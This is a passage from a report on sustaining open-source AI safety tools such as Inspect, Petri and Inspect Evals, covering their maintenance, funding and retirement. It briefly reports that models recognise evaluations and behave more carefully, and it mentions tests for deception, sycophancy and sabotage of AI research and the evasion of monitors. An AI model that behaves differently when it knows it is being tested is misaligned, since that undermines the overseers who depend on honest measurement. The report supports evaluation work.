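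Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which describes moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems directly. Two of the groups that did most to build the field have now turned away from the goal for which Nanda created TransformerLens.

We can only infer how this will affect public tools. Monitors for Claude have to work with Anthropic's own systems, so their code may be little use to others, and the company may not want to publish details that would help people evade the monitors. If the labs also publish less research on complete explanations, fewer newcomers may take up the subject, and public libraries get many of their contributors from these newcomers.

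The releases so far suggest the opposite. Anthropic published the code for natural language autoencoders in May 2026, well into the year in which its priorities were changing. In October it described an improved version of another new method, the Jacobian lens, which shows which concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released code, trained lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia in *Circuits Updates*. That work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, which gives the company a reason to care about tools for open models even while its staff concentrate on Claude.

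Changes in research methods may threaten some libraries more than any one lab's plans. Most current tools work with sparse autoencoders and similar learned features, with directions in the residual stream, or with models that describe activations in words. Researchers had largely stopped studying single neurons, in part because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If other researchers also return to neurons, TransformerLens will need few changes, because it can already record what any neuron does. SAELens would be at much greater risk because it serves a single method.

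## Upkeep of evaluation tools for frontier models

An evaluation tool gives a model tasks and scores what it does. Most of these tools only need to send text and read the reply, so outsiders can use them on closed models such as Claude, whose internals interpretability libraries can't access. But outsiders then depend on the companies' APIs, and often on the companies' models as graders, so keeping an evaluation tool useful takes more than repairing its code.

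### The parts of an evaluation tool

Inspect is an open-source framework for building and running such tests. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In Inspect's documentation, UK AISI describes a test as a combination of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset supplies the tasks. The solver puts them to the model, for example by adding instructions or letting it work in several steps, and the scorer grades the result. The tool also needs a working connection to the model. These parts age for different reasons:

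| Part | Why it ages | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Its dependencies change | Usually an error |
| Test content | Models solve it, train on it or recognise it | A normal-looking score |
| AI judge | A newer model replaces it | A normal-looking score |
| Connection to the model | Companies change or withdraw their interfaces | Usually an error |

Software in evaluation tools breaks for the same reasons as in fairness toolkits. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the page for a large collection of Inspect tests, warns that one test of scientific knowledge doesn't run on Python 3.13 or 3.14. The test needs the gensim package, which the collection installs only on Python 3.12 and lower. Anyone who tries to run the test will soon notice this problem, but a test with outdated content or a changed judge still produces a score without any such warning.

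### How test content goes out of date

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, shows how quickly a hard test can become easier for models. The best score on the full set was 8% in the paper Phan and colleagues published in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions. This doesn't seem to have restored much of the difficulty, as Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the refined version when Artificial Analysis tested it in October 2026.

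A test loses most of its value for comparing the best models well before those models score 100%. If two models score 96% and 97% on 1,000 questions, they differ by only ten questions, and a few mistakes in the answer key could account for that. The test can still be useful for smaller models, or for checking that a new setup works.

Test questions and answers can also leak into training data. Suppose a model can solve half of the questions in a 500-question test, but has memorised the answers to 100 that were online. It gets those 100 right and about 200 of the other 400, so it scores 60% instead of 50%. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who maintained the Inspect collection, call such leaks a persistent challenge in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. Keeping the questions private helps, but it also makes them harder for outsiders to check. Abbas and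 colleagues found it difficult to get results on private test sets because each research group restricts access in its own way.

How much a leak matters depends on the test's subject. Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards, suggested in a forum comment that before publishing a test, people ask whether they would mind AI companies training on it. They might mind if the test covers advanced mathematics, but might welcome it if the test covers moral reasoning under uncertainty. Even then, training on the test would make it a poor measure of how well the model reasons about cases it hasn't seen.

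Some tests become less informative because models recognise them as tests and behave more carefully. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem in Petri, its tool for testing models in simulated conversations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes. Researchers rewrote the scenarios to make them more realistic, and they added a checker that catches implausible moments in the simulation. On Claude models, the median fall in the rate of recognising a test was:

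- 21.7% with the rewritten scenarios alone
- 37.2% with the checker alone
- 47.3% with both

These reductions are relative, so a rate of 40% would drop to about 21% with both changes. They cover only cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned the test. Anthropic expected more realistic scenarios to also help when the model recognizes a test without saying so, but had no firm evidence of how much.

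The repair also led several models to take fewer surprising actions of their own accord. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunities to misbehave, which were less obvious in the new scenarios. The lower scores therefore didn't necessarily mean better behaviour. Rewriting a test can make its results more realistic but harder to compare with the old ones.

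### When the judge is a model

Many tools use another language model as a judge, because a program that can mark a multiple-choice answer can't easily tell whether a model deceived someone over 30 turns of conversation. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, explains in its documentation, *Inspect Petri*, that the judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions and gives a written justification.

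Replacing the judge can change the scores even if the tested model stays the same. Suppose a judge flags 30 of 200 transcripts from last year's model as deceptive (15%), and a year later a newer judge flags 20 of 200 from this year's model (10%). If the new judge also flags only 20 of last year's transcripts, the apparent one-third drop in deception came entirely from the change of judge. A researcher who kept the old transcripts can check this by having the new judge score them.

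Keeping the old judge would avoid the problem for as long as its maker offers it. An open-weight judge would last longer, since anyone can store a copy, but it might grade less well than the best closed models.

In January 2026 Anthropic used three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios on every tested model, and each judge scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per tested model (181 × 2 × 3). Using three judges makes the results less dependent on one company's judge, but it triples the scoring work, and all three will eventually need replacing.

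Judges can also refuse to score a transcript. Petri's release notes from Meridian Labs describe a fix for refusals that crashed that part of the test. Petri now keeps the transcript and records that it has no score. This is better than a crash, but missing scores can bias an average, because a judge is probably most likely to refuse the most harmful transcripts. If 90 transcripts score 1 for harm and 10 score 9, the average is 1.8. If the judge refuses five of the harmful ones and the researcher leaves them out, the average drops to about 1.4.

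### Changing connections to models

Evaluation tools reach closed models through interfaces that the companies control and often change. Safety's *Inspect-ai*, a copy of Inspect's release notes, shows that two consecutive versions of Inspect in spring 2025 had to adapt to new versions of Google's package, and the second also had to adapt to Mistral's. Petri has needed similar repairs because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok rejected, for different reasons, the format in which it described its simulated tools.

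These repairs are often small, but a framework that supports a dozen providers keeps needing them. A volunteer could fix one connection over a weekend and find another broken a month later.

Maintainers of an evaluation tool can't restore a model feature that a company has withdrawn. For example, Petri has an option that lets the auditor write the beginning of the tested model's reply. Many frontier models no longer allow this, so the option is now off by default. However well Meridian maintains Petri, researchers can't use those models to rerun experiments that depended on the option. Outsiders also can't recheck an old result on a closed model once the company has retired it.

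Testers can also lose their access. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, which a safety test may have to produce. An independent researcher could therefore lose an account by using the tool as intended. A government institute or a lab's own safety team can presumably arrange an exception more easily.

### Petri

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate the slow parts of testing how a model behaves, such as building a simulated environment and reading the transcripts. A researcher describes a situation in a short paragraph. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user and simulates any tools, while the tested model responds. A judge model scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). The launch version included 111 scenarios, which Anthropic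 tried on 14 frontier models. An update in January 2026 added 70 more scenarios.

Petri's main known users are Anthropic, which built it, and UK AISI, a government institute. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI used a pre-release version of Petri to build tests of Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

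#### The handover

In May 2026 Anthropic passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, along with a new version, 3.0. Anthropic said it did this to keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as "neutral and credible". It compared the move to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to the Linux Foundation. IT Brief New Zealand linked the decision to a wider argument about who should control the tools that test AI models. That autumn, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

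Version 3.0 of Petri separates the auditor from the tested model, so researchers can change one without changing the other. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. Petri also now works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Most commands from version 2.0 still work, but some internal functions have changed, so researchers may have to rewrite programs they built on Petri. Meridian Labs keeps the old version available.

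Meridian had experience with this kind of software before it took over Petri. According to Wikipedia's article *Joseph J. Allaire*, Allaire led the development of Inspect at UK AISI and then co-founded Meridian, a US nonprofit, in 2025. Petri was already built on Inspect. IBM's toolkits, by contrast, went to a foundation that offered legal and marketing services but no developers.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the introduction to Petri's documentation names Meridian's funders. Meridian's nonprofit status isn't enough to confirm the claim that it is independent, because a nonprofit that got most of its money from one lab would have a reason to avoid upsetting that lab.

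#### Activity since the transfer

The early signs are good. PyPI (2026) lists four versions of Petri 3 from April 2026, just before the announcement, and by 30 May the project had reached version 3.0.9. The package feed for Dish shows a release on 13 May, after the handover. Both feeds list Kai Fronsdal, the first author of the original Petri, as the package author. This suggests the original developer stayed after the handover, though the listing doesn't prove who did the work.

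Activity in the first month doesn't show whether Meridian will still be maintaining Petri in 2029. IBM's toolkits also kept getting updates after their transfer, but two of the three later stalled.

#### What became independent

Anthropic, whose models Petri tests, no longer controls the official version after the transfer. It can't decide alone which scenarios to add or how the default scoring works, so OpenAI and Google have less reason to distrust the tool. Petri is also better protected from a change in Anthropic's priorities. Promptfoo, by contrast, came under a model developer's control when OpenAI bought it.

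Anthropic still influences Petri, though. Its researchers wrote the original scenarios and scoring dimensions, so they made many of the early choices about what counts as bad behaviour. The example commands in Petri's documentation use one Claude model as the auditor and another as the judge, with an OpenAI model as the target. Users can pick other models, but people often copy examples, as the participants in Deng's study did with fairness toolkits. If Claude judges gave slightly higher scores to Claude's style of answer, many users' results would carry that bias even though a nonprofit runs the project. Using judges from several companies, as Anthropic did in January, would help reveal it.

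Some dependence on Anthropic is useful, because a lab that tests every new model with Petri has a strong reason to report problems and contribute fixes. But it could also build a private version and contribute less to the public one, as companies have done with other tools.

Petri also depends more on a small group of people than its list of users suggests. PyPI's *JJ Allaire* lists 15 projects on one account, including Inspect, the Inspect collection and the Petri add-ons Bloom and Dish. Other accounts may have the same publishing rights, so this doesn't show that the projects depend on one person. But if the same few people maintain the framework and the tools built on it, losing one person could slow repairs to all of the projects.

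### Inspect

UK AISI made Inspect open source in May 2024. By November, UK AISI had counted more than 50 contributors, including people at other AI safety institutes, frontier labs and safety research organisations. Inspect's known users now include METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, as well as Anthropic, Hugging Face and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

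pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* shows about 3.7 million downloads in 30 days, more than 20 times Fairlearn's count in 2024. Many of these are automated installs (one old version alone had 1.5 million downloads in a quarter), so the names of the organisations are better evidence of Inspect's importance.

Inspect also changes quickly. Version 0.3.225 came out on 23 May 2026, and six months later the collection of tests required at least version 0.3.285, an increase of 60 version numbers, or about ten a month. Fairlearn had one release in the first half of 2026. Inspect's pace shows that it has active developers, but everyone who builds on it has to keep updating or stay on an old version.

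### The shared collection of tests

Inspect provides the tools to run tests, but most of the tests are in a separate collection, Inspect Evals, which UK AISI launched in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Different teams maintain Inspect and Inspect Evals. The collection grew from more than 70 tests in July 2025 to more than 120 by May 2026. The tests cover subjects such as coding, cybersecurity and the strength of models' safeguards.

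Many organisations rely on the collection so that they don't have to run unmaintained research code. Arcadia Impact's autumn 2025 funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, lists UK AISI, CAISI, METR and the research institute RAND among the collection's users. Some use the tests to check that a new model is connected properly before large-scale testing, and others to make sense of an unusual result. According to a UK AISI employee quoted in the appeal, CAISI based its version of one cybersecurity test on the collection's copy. A mistake in one test can therefore affect testing by two governments. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge the risk that central collections could become "single points of failure".

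#### How maintainers checked new tests

Until May 2026 the collection's maintainers reviewed the code of each new test. Volunteers wrote much of that code, working for five weeks in groups of five to ten engineers under a project manager. Each volunteer wrote a plan, had it reviewed, converted a published test to Inspect's format and checked a partner's work. Reviewers also read the logs by hand, because a model can fail a task when the tool it needs is broken, and the score alone won't show why.

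The maintainers then ran a frontier model on the new version and compared the score with the published one. If the two differed by more than 5%, they investigated. Differences this large were fairly common because researchers often leave out details such as the exact settings of the model they tested.

To save money, volunteers often ran only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 would buy. A small sample makes the 5% limit hard to apply. If a model's true score is 60% and the check uses 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A correct copy would then miss the published score by more than 5 points roughly 30% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points and false alarms become rare. Small samples can also miss faults that affect only a few questions.

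Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing models' answers question by question. Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions and score 70% and 66%. Treating their answers as unrelated gives a margin of error of 5.8 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. But if the models were both right or both wrong on 440 questions, only A was right on 40, and only B was right on 20, the margin is 3.0 points and the gap is probably real. Maintainers could use the same method to check whether a repair has changed a test's results, by scoring one model before and after the repair.

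#### Broken tests

The appeal doesn't give the number of tests that have needed repair, but it describes the problems users had. Some tests crashed because of coding mistakes, and some tests stopped working entirely when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of a package. Other faults produced no error message, such as when a tool was badly configured or a model got a high score without doing the task. Users who didn't trust the tests ran their own checks, so several organisations probably duplicated each other's work.

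Some of these faults were there from the start. A research group usually writes a test for one paper and has little reason to make it reliable enough for a government to use before a model's release. Abbas and colleagues list "buggy reference implementations" among the main obstacles. Part of the maintainers' work was therefore finishing software its original developers had considered done.

#### From one package to a register

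On 8 May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. Contributors now keep new tests in their own repositories and add a short entry for each to a public register. *About the Register* explains that "maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package was not sustainable". Each test needs fixed versions of its dependencies to keep giving the same results, but the versions needed by 120 tests conflict with one another. Thorough reviews also took so much effort that they discouraged contributors.

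The register solves the first problem well. Users install each outside test separately, so an update to one can't break another. The person who wrote a test, rather than the maintainers, now has to repair it. That person may be a student about to graduate, so a register can fill up with tests that nobody maintains. The register's checks are also lighter, and most of them inform users about a test's quality without blocking its entry.

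By November 2026 the maintainers had further restricted contributions to the main package. They accept code only from people they have approved in advance, and ask everyone else to report faults and upload the logs that show them. This protects the reviewers' time, which was also scarce at Fairlearn, but it may reduce the number of people who learn the code well enough to take over maintenance.

#### Who pays for the collection

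UK AISI paid Arcadia Impact to maintain the collection from January 2025. That autumn, Arcadia asked for funding to double its staff from 1.5 full-time posts to 3. Because of budget limits and a new requirement to include sales tax, it got enough for 1.2. The collection had about 90 tests at the time, or 75 per full-time post.

Arcadia calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, presumably per week, to respond to most pull requests and bug reports within three days. It expected to have fewer than 45. It asked donors on Manifund for $50,000 to cover September to November 2025. Neel Nanda, who had also paid for work on TransformerLens, gave the last $20,000, and Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested support of "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars".

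The lower end of that range is about right for basic upkeep. With the donations, Arcadia had £90,000 to fund three posts for three months, or £360,000 a year. That is a small sum for the governments that use the collection, yet two safety tools with users at major organisations needed funding from the same individual donor in one year.

Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection and published version 0.30.0 on 23 November 2026. Its page credits UK AISI and Arcadia with helping to found the project but lists no current funders.

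#### If the government's priorities changed

UK AISI is involved in Inspect, Petri and, at least until recently, the collection of tests, so a change in its budget or aims could affect all three. A small example of the early effects came in autumn 2025, when the tests stayed online but the maintainers expected slower replies and a growing backlog of unfixed bugs. Users might not notice such problems for months, especially if a test still ran but gave a wrong score.

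A cut would probably do less harm to Inspect itself than to the collection of tests. Inspect's MIT licence lets anyone continue developing the code, its lead developer has co-founded an organisation outside the government, and several labs and evaluators need it for their daily work. But each organisation cares about only some of the tests in the collection. METR, for example, might repair the ones for AI agents and leave the rest.

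The government could also keep funding the institute but change its priorities. In 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute to put more emphasis on security. If the institute concentrated on cyberattacks and weapons, it might let tests of deception or flattery go out of date. Outsiders would find this harder to spot than a funding cut, since the repository would still look active.

### Other evaluation tools

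Several other organisations have released evaluation tools, with different kinds of backing:

| Tool | Who released it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group | Run published tests on many models |
| HELM | Stanford University | Compare models on several measures, not just accuracy |
| Evals | OpenAI | Build tests and share them in a public collection |
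| simple-evals | OpenAI | Run a small set of standard tests |
| Vivaria | METR | Run tests of AI agents |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Help testers attack generative models |
| garak | Nvidia | Scan language models for weaknesses |

Microsoft still promoted PyRIT in its 2026 transparency report, so it has at least not dropped PyRIT for newer projects, the way it seems to have dropped the Responsible AI Toolbox.

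In July 2025, OpenAI announced on the simple-evals project page that it would stop updating the repository for new models and results but would keep reference versions of three tests. Users can still read how OpenAI ran those tests, and they know not to expect new results.

METR has moved towards Inspect. In March 2026 METR (2026) advertised for an engineer to run Inspect and Hawk, METR's own software for using Inspect on cloud computers. The advertisement gives no reason for the move from Vivaria, but sharing a framework clearly reduces METR's maintenance work. When Google changes its interface, one repair to Inspect now serves all its users, and METR's engineers have to maintain only the code specific to their work. The drawback is that more of the field's results now depend on the same code. If a fault in Inspect slightly lowered scores, METR and UK AISI could both get the same wrong answer,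 which would then appear to be independently confirmed.

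## Practices that keep safety tools usable, and their costs

Nobody has yet run a controlled trial of maintenance practices for safety tools. The evidence for most practices comes from comparing a handful of projects or from studies of other software. The only support for a few practices is that they target a known cause of failure.

### Before release

A team can maintain its code as a product or publish it as a research artefact, which lets others check a paper but comes with no promise of updates. Both are reasonable, but they look much the same on GitHub, so users may mistake an artefact for a product and build on code that nobody will repair. Nesbitt, in *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, uses the term "thesis orphan" for one common result, in which a graduate student leaves, the laboratory still owns the repository, and nobody there gets academic credit for maintaining someone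 else's software.

Telling users whether developers will maintain the code takes about an hour of writing. A research group could state which version of PyTorch it tested and that it plans no updates. Some developers already display a "no maintenance intended" badge. A company could name two maintainers and promise to fix bugs until a given date. The main drawback is that a launch attracts fewer users if the developers admit that the code may not last. The label can also turn out to be wrong, because a company may break its promise or unmaintained code may become so popular that people depend on it anyway.

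Keeping the core of a tool small limits the damage when dependencies change. In the earlier illustration, a tool with 12 dependencies, each with a 10% chance of a breaking change, had a 72% chance of breaking within a year. If the core needs only four of those packages, its chance of breaking drops to 34% (1 − 0.9^4). The other eight packages are as likely to break as before, but if each belongs to a separate adapter, a breaking change in one disables only that adapter.

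TransformerLens now puts its model-specific code in adapters, but the redesign took a paid engineer months. Splitting up a tool doesn't help if the parts still conflict, as they do in AI Explainability 360. Adapters can also lose their maintainers, especially if outsiders write them.

Automatic tests can catch a breaking change before users do. A scheduled job installs the newest version of every dependency, runs the tool and alerts the maintainers to any failure. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend such tests where they are feasible, along with lock files, which list the exact versions that worked. A project needs both, because lock files help people reproduce old results but don't show whether the tool still works for someone installing it today with newer dependencies.

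For a safety tool, the test has to compare numbers across versions as well as look for crashes. After an upgrade, a fairness toolkit should still find a gap of 18 percentage points in the loan example, and an evaluation tool should still give the same grades to a stored set of answers. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (Dang, Dao and Jiang, 2026) describes a collection of tools for AI agents that works partly in this way. Users report failures, and the cases that maintainers accept become tests for later versions. The experiments showed that agents did better with this collection than with an older one, but didn't measure whether the maintenance process kept the tools accurate over time.

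Someone still has to read the alerts, and a test covers only the behaviour its writer thought of. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2026 report from Spotify that an automated dependency upgrade had passed its safety checks and then failed in production. Spotify had users who would notice the failure, but if an upgrade slightly lowers every model's deception score, people may just conclude that the models have improved.

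### Two paid maintainers and an employer that needs the tool

A second paid maintainer from a different employer protects a project against one resignation or one change of company strategy. Suppose each employer independently has a 20% chance per year of withdrawing its maintainer. A project with one maintainer then has a 49% chance of losing that person within three years (1 − 0.8^3). If a project has two maintainers and can replace a departing one by the start of the next year, it is left with nobody only if both leave in the same year. The chance of that is 4% a year, or about 12% over three years.

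The 20% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the two employers decide independently, which may not be true. If both maintainers are paid from grants by the same small group of donors, both could lose their income in the same month. The direct evidence for this practice is also modest. Fairlearn has maintainers from several organisations and still publishes releases, and OpenStack projects with one dominant company were less likely to survive, but neither fact isolates the effect of a second employer.

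A second maintainer can also review the first one's code. The main cost is another salary, with some money also spent on coordination. Two people with equal power can block each other, and Nesbitt describes projects that froze because their co-maintainers had fallen out. A written rule for settling disputes helps, and so does giving publishing rights to people at both employers, so that one lost account can't stop releases.

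Paying a known engineer to help maintain a tool is safer than waiting for a stranger to volunteer, because an overworked maintainer may be tempted to accept any help. In the attack on xz, a widely used compression tool, someone spent about two years winning the trust of its only maintainer, became a co-maintainer and then released a version with a hidden way in for attackers.

The organisation that funds a tool should also use it in its own work, because its engineers will then notice faults quickly and have a reason to fix them. Anthropic uses Petri, and Neuronpedia uses its own engine. However, internal use wasn't enough to save Google's What-If Tool, and it can draw work away from the public version. Nesbitt calls a project "shadow-maintained" when the real development happens inside the company, while the public repository gets an occasional copy of the code and outsiders' bug reports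 go unanswered. A company can reduce this risk by having its own staff install the public releases, though this would slow its engineers a little because they would have to publish a change before relying on it.

### A three-year budget

Two grant requests from 2025 give a rough idea of what it costs to keep a safety tool usable. Bryce Meyer's request for TransformerLens works out at $60,000 a year, and adding 50% for taxes, holidays and computing brings that to $90,000. Arcadia Impact's budget for Inspect Evals works out at £120,000 per post per year.

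| Basis | One maintainer for a year | One for three years | Two for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer's request | $60,000 | $180,000 | $360,000 |
| The same plus half | $90,000 | $270,000 | $540,000 |
| Arcadia's posts | £120,000 | £360,000 | £720,000 |

The dollar figures are low for experienced engineers, and Arcadia's figure is probably closer to the full cost to an employer. None of the rows includes the hardware needed to study very large models.

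Three years is a sensible minimum for a grant because half of the robustness tools had become inactive by the time they were about three and a half years old. A one-year grant covers the period when a new tool is least likely to be abandoned. But a longer grant commits money to a tool that may prove useless, so a funder could make each year's payment after checking that people still use the tool and that its maintainers still publish new versions.

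### Who could pay

Each kind of funder has already supported some of these tools, and each has a typical weakness:

| Funder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs | Engineers who use the tool every day | May change priorities, and often have models that the tool tests |
| Individual donors and charitable funds | Fast, and willing to support independent people | Short grants that depend on a few decisions |
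| Governments | Larger sums and an interest in public goods | Budgets and political aims change |
| Software foundations | Neutral ownership and legal help | Usually pay for few or no developers |

A mix of funders therefore seems safer than a single funder. A lab could lend an engineer, a government could pay another maintainer, and a foundation could own the project's name. This takes more negotiation than a single grant, and each funder could easily assume that another will cover a shortfall.

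Governments have the most experience paying for open-source upkeep at scale. According to NGI's *Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source Software Development*, the European Commission's Next Generation Internet programme provided €140 million for over 1,200 projects between 2019 and 2024. That averages about €117,000 per project, enough to pay roughly one maintainer for a year or two. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency invests around €19 million a year in the security and maintenance of critical software.

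The agency's Sovereign Tech Fund was unusual in paying for long-term maintenance instead of prototypes. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, each project gets a programme manager, reports progress in whatever format is convenient and submits a final report. The fund supports software below the application layer, meaning components used to build other programs. An interpretability library or a set of model tests might not qualify, although some of the packages they depend on could.

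Evidence that such funding works has been slow to appear. The Sovereign Tech Fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* draws on interviews with six of the first nine projects and mostly covers their experience of the application, contract and support. A later analysis used similar unfunded projects to estimate what the funded repositories would have done without the money. Compared with that estimate, funding significantly increased commits, pull requests and new issues, but had no significant effect on releases, the number of contributors or closed issues.

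Those results are encouraging for developers and less so for users, who install releases. They also suggest that money alone won't protect a project against losing its main developer, because the number of contributors didn't clearly rise. Funding may still have had effects that weren't statistically significant, especially on releases, which are rare. A funder who wants releases or a second maintainer should probably write them into the contract rather than expect more activity to produce them.

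Donations don't consistently lead to more development either, according to research cited in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026). Some of the money may have gone to other useful things, such as servers or time off for an exhausted maintainer. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) adds that payment can change contributors' incentives and the balance between paid and voluntary work. For example, a volunteer may reasonably stop fixing bugs for free when a colleague starts being paid to do it.

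Grants also end, which can leave a project that has grown to need full-time staff relying on work done in evenings and on weekends. Nesbitt calls this a "funding cliff". The funder's logo often stays on the page, so the project still looks well supported. A funder can help by announcing whether it will renew a grant at least six months before it ends, which gives the maintainers time to find other money or cut the tool down to what volunteers can manage.

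More public money may become available. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* presents a study proposing an EU-wide fund that would cover maintenance as one of five areas and receive at least €350 million from the EU's next long-term budget. Over seven years, that would be €50 million a year, more than twice what the German agency spends. GitHub, which hosts much of the software concerned and would benefit from its upkeep, accepts that even this would not be enough.

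#### Sharing infrastructure

Funders could also pay for fewer tools. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers who deploy open models face duplicated safety tools that often don't work together, and that rapid change in AI makes the tools hard to keep up to date. Its five research priorities include safety infrastructure for the whole ecosystem and content filters that keep working as models change.

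One of the paper's authors works at ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open-source tools for online safety. Such an organisation could employ a few maintainers to look after many tools, which would spread the cost of testing and security work. This would address the problem IBM's toolkits had when they moved to a foundation that supplied no developers. The danger is that many projects would then depend on one budget. The convening's proposals also come from discussion among experts, and nobody has yet measured whether safety tools last longer under a shared organisation than as separate projects.

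### What users should record

People who rely on a safety tool can protect their results even if the tool dies. Owotogbe and colleagues propose recording the details of each robustness tool in an *AI bill of materials*, an inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. The name of the tool isn't enough, because two versions may give different results. An entry for a test with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox might look like this:

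| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Repository | Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox |
| Version | 1.20.1, with the commit identifier |
| Date of the test | 21 January 2026 |
| Dependencies | Attached lock file, including the PyTorch version |
| Settings | The attack, its strength and the images used |
| Known limits | Attacks that the test didn't cover |
| Maintenance status | Active on 21 January 2026 (commit in the previous 180 days) |

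The date and the rule in the last row matter because the label can change quickly. By one service's count, the same toolbox became inactive in May 2026, so a regulator who read only "active" in June would have been misled.

For tests of language models, the record should also name the exact model tested and the model that acted as judge, and include the full transcripts in case a company retires either model.

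Most of this takes very little work if the software writes the record automatically at the end of each test. Reconstructing the record later is much harder, as the attempt to rerun old machine-learning notebooks showed. Records can still be inadequate if nobody checks them, so a team should occasionally ask a colleague to reproduce a number from its record.

A runnable copy of a tool is better than a list of the software versions it needs. The usual form is a *container*, a file that packages a program with the software it needs. Organisations should build the container while the tool still works and store it themselves, since the public files it was built from can disappear. Containers take up storage. They also keep old security holes, so they should run on an isolated machine. A container doesn't preserve a closed model that the tool uses on a company's servers, or guarantee that future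 graphics cards will run today's code.

Keeping copies of everything would be excessive for a small team. *Designing Abandabot*, based on interviews with 22 open-source maintainers, found four factors that determine how much an abandoned dependency matters: how deeply it is built into the project, whether alternatives exist, how important its function is, and outside pressures. An attack library that a hospital uses to justify a safety decision would rank high on most of these factors, unlike a charting package.

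### Ending a tool responsibly

Many users of an abandoned package never replace it. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025) studied 28,100 widely used JavaScript packages, each with at least 10,000 downloads in some month. They counted a package as abandoned if its developers had said it was, or if it had at least two years of regular activity followed by two years of none. By this strict test, 4,108 packages (15%) were abandoned between 2015 and 2020.

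The researchers then followed 2,288 projects that depended directly on one of those packages and were still being developed. Only 419 (18%) removed the package, after an average of 13.5 months. Developers responded about as often to ordinary updates (17%), but 44% installed security patches. Projects were more likely to remove an abandoned package if they had better documentation and contribution rules, or if they kept their other dependencies up to date.

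Projects removed abandoned packages that had an explicit notice at 1.58 times the rate of those that had gone quiet without one (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). If 18% of users would drop a silent package over some period, the higher rate would raise that to about 27%, so most users would still keep it. The comparison is observational, and some of the difference may come from other things that developers who write notices do, such as recommending a replacement. But a notice takes only minutes to write, so it would be worthwhile even if its effect were much smaller.

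The CHAOSS *Practitioner Guide*, from a project that develops measures of open-source health, recommends putting the notice at the top of the repository's front page, in the package index and in the documentation. If a company retires a tool that people still use, the guide suggests giving them about six months to move before security fixes stop. Maintainers should use that time to resolve open pull requests, fix known security problems and look for someone to take over. The guide also suggests depositing the code with Software Heritage, a public archive, in case the hosting site changes.

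Six months of fixes would cost $30,000 to $45,000 at the rates above if the work were full-time, though a small tool would need far less. Software can do some of the clerical work. According to Fast Wonder Blog's *from active to archive shepherding repositories through their sunset* (2026), an open-source office in the US government has built programs that automate parts of the process, including one that prepares a checklist and updates the documentation.

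A named successor lets users keep the same package name, but a carelessly chosen one can be worse than no successor. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) describes how the JavaScript package event-stream passed in 2018 to a volunteer who added code to steal cryptocurrency. The project had looked healthier than before because the new maintainer was doing the work. An evaluation tool would be an attractive target, since it often handles passwords for companies' models and may run on machines that hold unreleased models. The old maintainer should choose someone with a known record and require a second person to approve releases for a while. A group of volunteers who adopt abandoned packages could also take over, although few of them may understand an interpretability library.

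If no successor appears, the maintainers should leave a final version that works. It should include a lock file, a container and one example with its expected output, so that a new user can check within minutes whether their copy runs correctly. Such a release would have helped users of Google's Model Card Toolkit more than the 14 months in which the project only appeared to be open to contributions.

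### The case for letting tools die

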